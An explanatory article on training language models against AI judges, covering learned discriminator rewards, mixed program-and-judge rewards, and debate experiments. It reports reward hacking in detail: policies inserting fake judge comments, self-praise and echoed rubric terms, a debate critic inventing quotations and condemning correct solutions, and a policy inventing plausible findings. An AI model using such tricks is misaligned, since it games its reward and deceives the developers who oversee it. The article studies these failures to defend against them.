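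The experts who marked the finance answers also saw the human-written references, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from reading the same text. The experiment tested only judging, without a policy that was learning to exploit the judge. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, a judge with a correct reference still accepted answers with no content.

### A judge that learns to recognise human work

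A collection of good answers can also supply the reward, without anyone comparing answers one by one. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a judge to tell reference answers from the policy's answers. The policy's reward for an answer is the probability the judge gives to that answer being a reference. Both models keep learning, but the researchers pause the judge's updates when it becomes too accurate, so that the policy still has something to learn from.

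If the judge sees equal numbers of each kind, an ideal judge would give answer $y$ the score

$$D(y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)+\pi(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the answer among the references and $\pi$ its probability under the policy. The same reasoning applies to a feature of the answers. If 1% of real research abstracts are about oysters but 20% of the policy's are, then being about oysters implies a probability of only 1/21, or about 5%, that an abstract is real. A trick therefore loses its value as the policy uses it more, which does not happen with a fixed judge.

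Bou and colleagues first tried three tasks with exact answers, which they used as references. The policy had to multiply four-digit numbers, write a sum that reaches a target, and work out a molecule's formula from a written code for its structure. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Training | Multiplication | Reaching a target | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
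| Reward from a smaller learning judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Reward from a larger learning judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Direct imitation of the references | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |

Training with the larger judges matched or beat training with the answer key, although it ran for longer. On molecular formulas, simple imitation worked best, so the method took more resources and gave a worse result. The figures are each policy's best results on the test problems at any point in training, and a developer without known answers could not have told which version scored best.

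Bou and colleagues next trained two policies to write abstracts of research papers, one with a learning judge and, for comparison, one with a frozen judge. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the prompt given to the policy didn't mention the subject. The frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical. With the frozen judge, the policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With the learning judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and the variety of topics recovered to about its starting level. A language model classified the subjects.

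The frozen judge, like the gold judge in Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, received too few answers at once to detect the repetition. A learning judge can detect it because its training data include many of the policy's recent answers. The two judges also differed in size, prompt and type of reward, so the learning judge's updates may not explain the whole difference.

Finally, the researchers trained a policy to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. People who had a biomedical PhD, or were studying for one, saw a real abstract and a generated one and tried to pick out the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time when the trained policy had written it, which is close to chance. They chose wrongly 44% of the time for the same model before training and 37% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Five AI judges chose wrongly only 35% of the time.

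These results measure resemblance to human work rather than quality. A model given only a title has to invent the preliminary findings it reports, and the learning judge rewarded it for inventing them plausibly. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real research results in future. Until then, the references keep the policy's output close to what a good abstract looks like, but they do not check its claims.

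### Mixing rules with judged rewards

Developers can also combine a judge's score with a program's check on the same task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an AI agent, such as what a terminal will print after a command. An AI judge rates five aspects of each prediction from 1 to 5, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score of up to 25. A program also scores some predictions, as either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

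The policy learned to put praise for itself in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and it repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The team credits the program's checks with providing a stable reference that helped counter this. The team also had the judge require exact matches where only one output was possible, and removed everything except the prediction itself before the judge saw it. Because these measures were used together, it is hard to say how much the program's checks contributed.

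If the ratio is a weighting of the two scores, the program's check may contribute only modestly. An answer that failed it would lose 2.5 points out of 25, while raising the judge's average rating by one point would gain 4.5. A trick that raised the rating by 0.6 would more than make up for a wrong prediction. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, a much rarer check could remove far more of the policy's reward whenever it applied. The share of answers a developer checks is therefore a poor guide to protection unless the reader also knows how much reward a failed check removes.

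The Qwen team also tried a method similar to Bou and colleagues', using a judge to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. The policy barely improved. When the prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for choosing between them, so its verdicts were mostly noise. Bou and colleagues may avoid this problem by using a probability instead of a verdict. If the judge cannot tell the answers apart, it can give them all about 50%, which leaves the policy unchanged.

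### Training with an opponent

All these methods need somebody to supply correct or exemplary answers, whereas debate is meant for tasks where nobody can. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models by having two AI systems argue before a judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent looking for the flaw.

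An early test gave this some support. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading questions. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, but it did not improve when a model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also reduces reward hacking. The policy was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the problems resembled competition problems for strong high-school students. One player, Alice, wrote a solution. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, wrote a critique of it. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read everything and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favoured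 Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The same policy played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the judge's alone, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three runs without debate, four with it and one with known answers.

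After the peak, accuracy without debate fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With debate, accuracy stayed near its highest level for the rest of the run. That plateau is more useful to developers than two extra points, because without known answers they cannot tell when to stop.

The policy trained without an opponent learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not learn this trick when trained with debate, but still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

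The team also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Debate helped this weakened judge more than the normal one, and letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped further. With that reply, training against the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as training against the normal judge with a single critique. Other changes did not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up reward hacking, and requiring numbered steps lowered the peak.

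### When the critic fools the judge

Bob could also exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main results come from runs that limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Bob still used bold type and capital letters, and raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. In most runs, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them because he received more reward for doing so.

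Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about Bob's honesty, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of guilt. They worry more about the word limit, since it could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. They think the critic will probably learn to exploit the judge during debate training unless developers restrict the players.

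In a separate experiment, the team used the known answers to reward Bob, the critic, for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob improved only slowly at this, but learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for that instead. Some of the difficulty therefore lay in persuading the judge.

Debate also gives the judge no source of knowledge outside the models. Bob shares Alice's weights, so both players will probably miss an error that the policy cannot recognise. Debate does add an incentive to look for errors, and this seems to have been enough to help in maths, where checking a step is often easier than finding it.

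### Less favourable results

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated both sides on competition maths problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged. Training through debate produced more accurate solutions than training without an opponent, but less accurate ones than training on known answers.

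However, the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the other player could no longer reply. A stronger judge got worse more slowly, but debate with that judge had no clear advantage in accuracy. These results come from a single run of each kind, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison.

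Accuracy can rise even as the judge deteriorates, because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the acceptance rate for correct solutions from 90% to 20%, and for wrong ones from 40% to 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it accepts them at four times the rate of wrong ones, so training still favours correct answers.

The critic spoke last in the basic version of both experiments, so speaking order cannot explain why DeepMind's judge held up better. The length of the critiques might explain it, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times DeepMind's longest limit. Their policy could also solve most of the problems before training, which left the critic with fewer real errors to find.

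Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 study of 10 programming problems, found that selecting the solution a judge rated highest from up to 20 lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic brought only small further gains that could have been due to chance. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Choosing among 20 answers applies mild optimisation pressure compared with a full training run, so a policy may need longer to learn how to beat a frozen critic.

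The judge must also be able to follow the argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates without any training in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. Some of the judges that failed summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. DeepMind's weakened judge benefited from debate, so it was presumably still above that level.

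### People as designers and auditors

The word limit is an example of the designing and auditing that Brown-Cohen and Kenton would leave to people while AI systems do the rating. The researchers noticed that Bob was winning nearly everything and changed the game. Collecting more human ratings of individual solutions would not have changed it. But they could confirm the change had worked because they had the known answers. For tasks without known answers, they suggest measuring success with a more powerful judge kept out of training, but this would miss any errors the two judges share.

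Krumdick and colleagues disagree that people can stop judging individual answers. They argue that developers can trust an AI judge only if it can already answer the question or has a correct reference, and that people will have to verify references. Wells and colleagues take a position in between. A debate can break a difficult question into smaller claims, and they think developers can be confident in the result only where people can judge the smallest claims. Developers could then train the AI judge to match people's judgements of such claims. Wells and colleagues are unsure how much judging people should do beyond that.

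How much an audit can replace depends on how common the error is and how hard it is to recognise. Reading ten answers would have been enough to expose the policy that impersonated its judge, since about nine of them would have contained the trick. If a trick appears in only 2% of answers, an auditor has to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The auditor must also recognise the error, and spotting a wrong step in a competition-level solution requires a known answer or a great deal of time.
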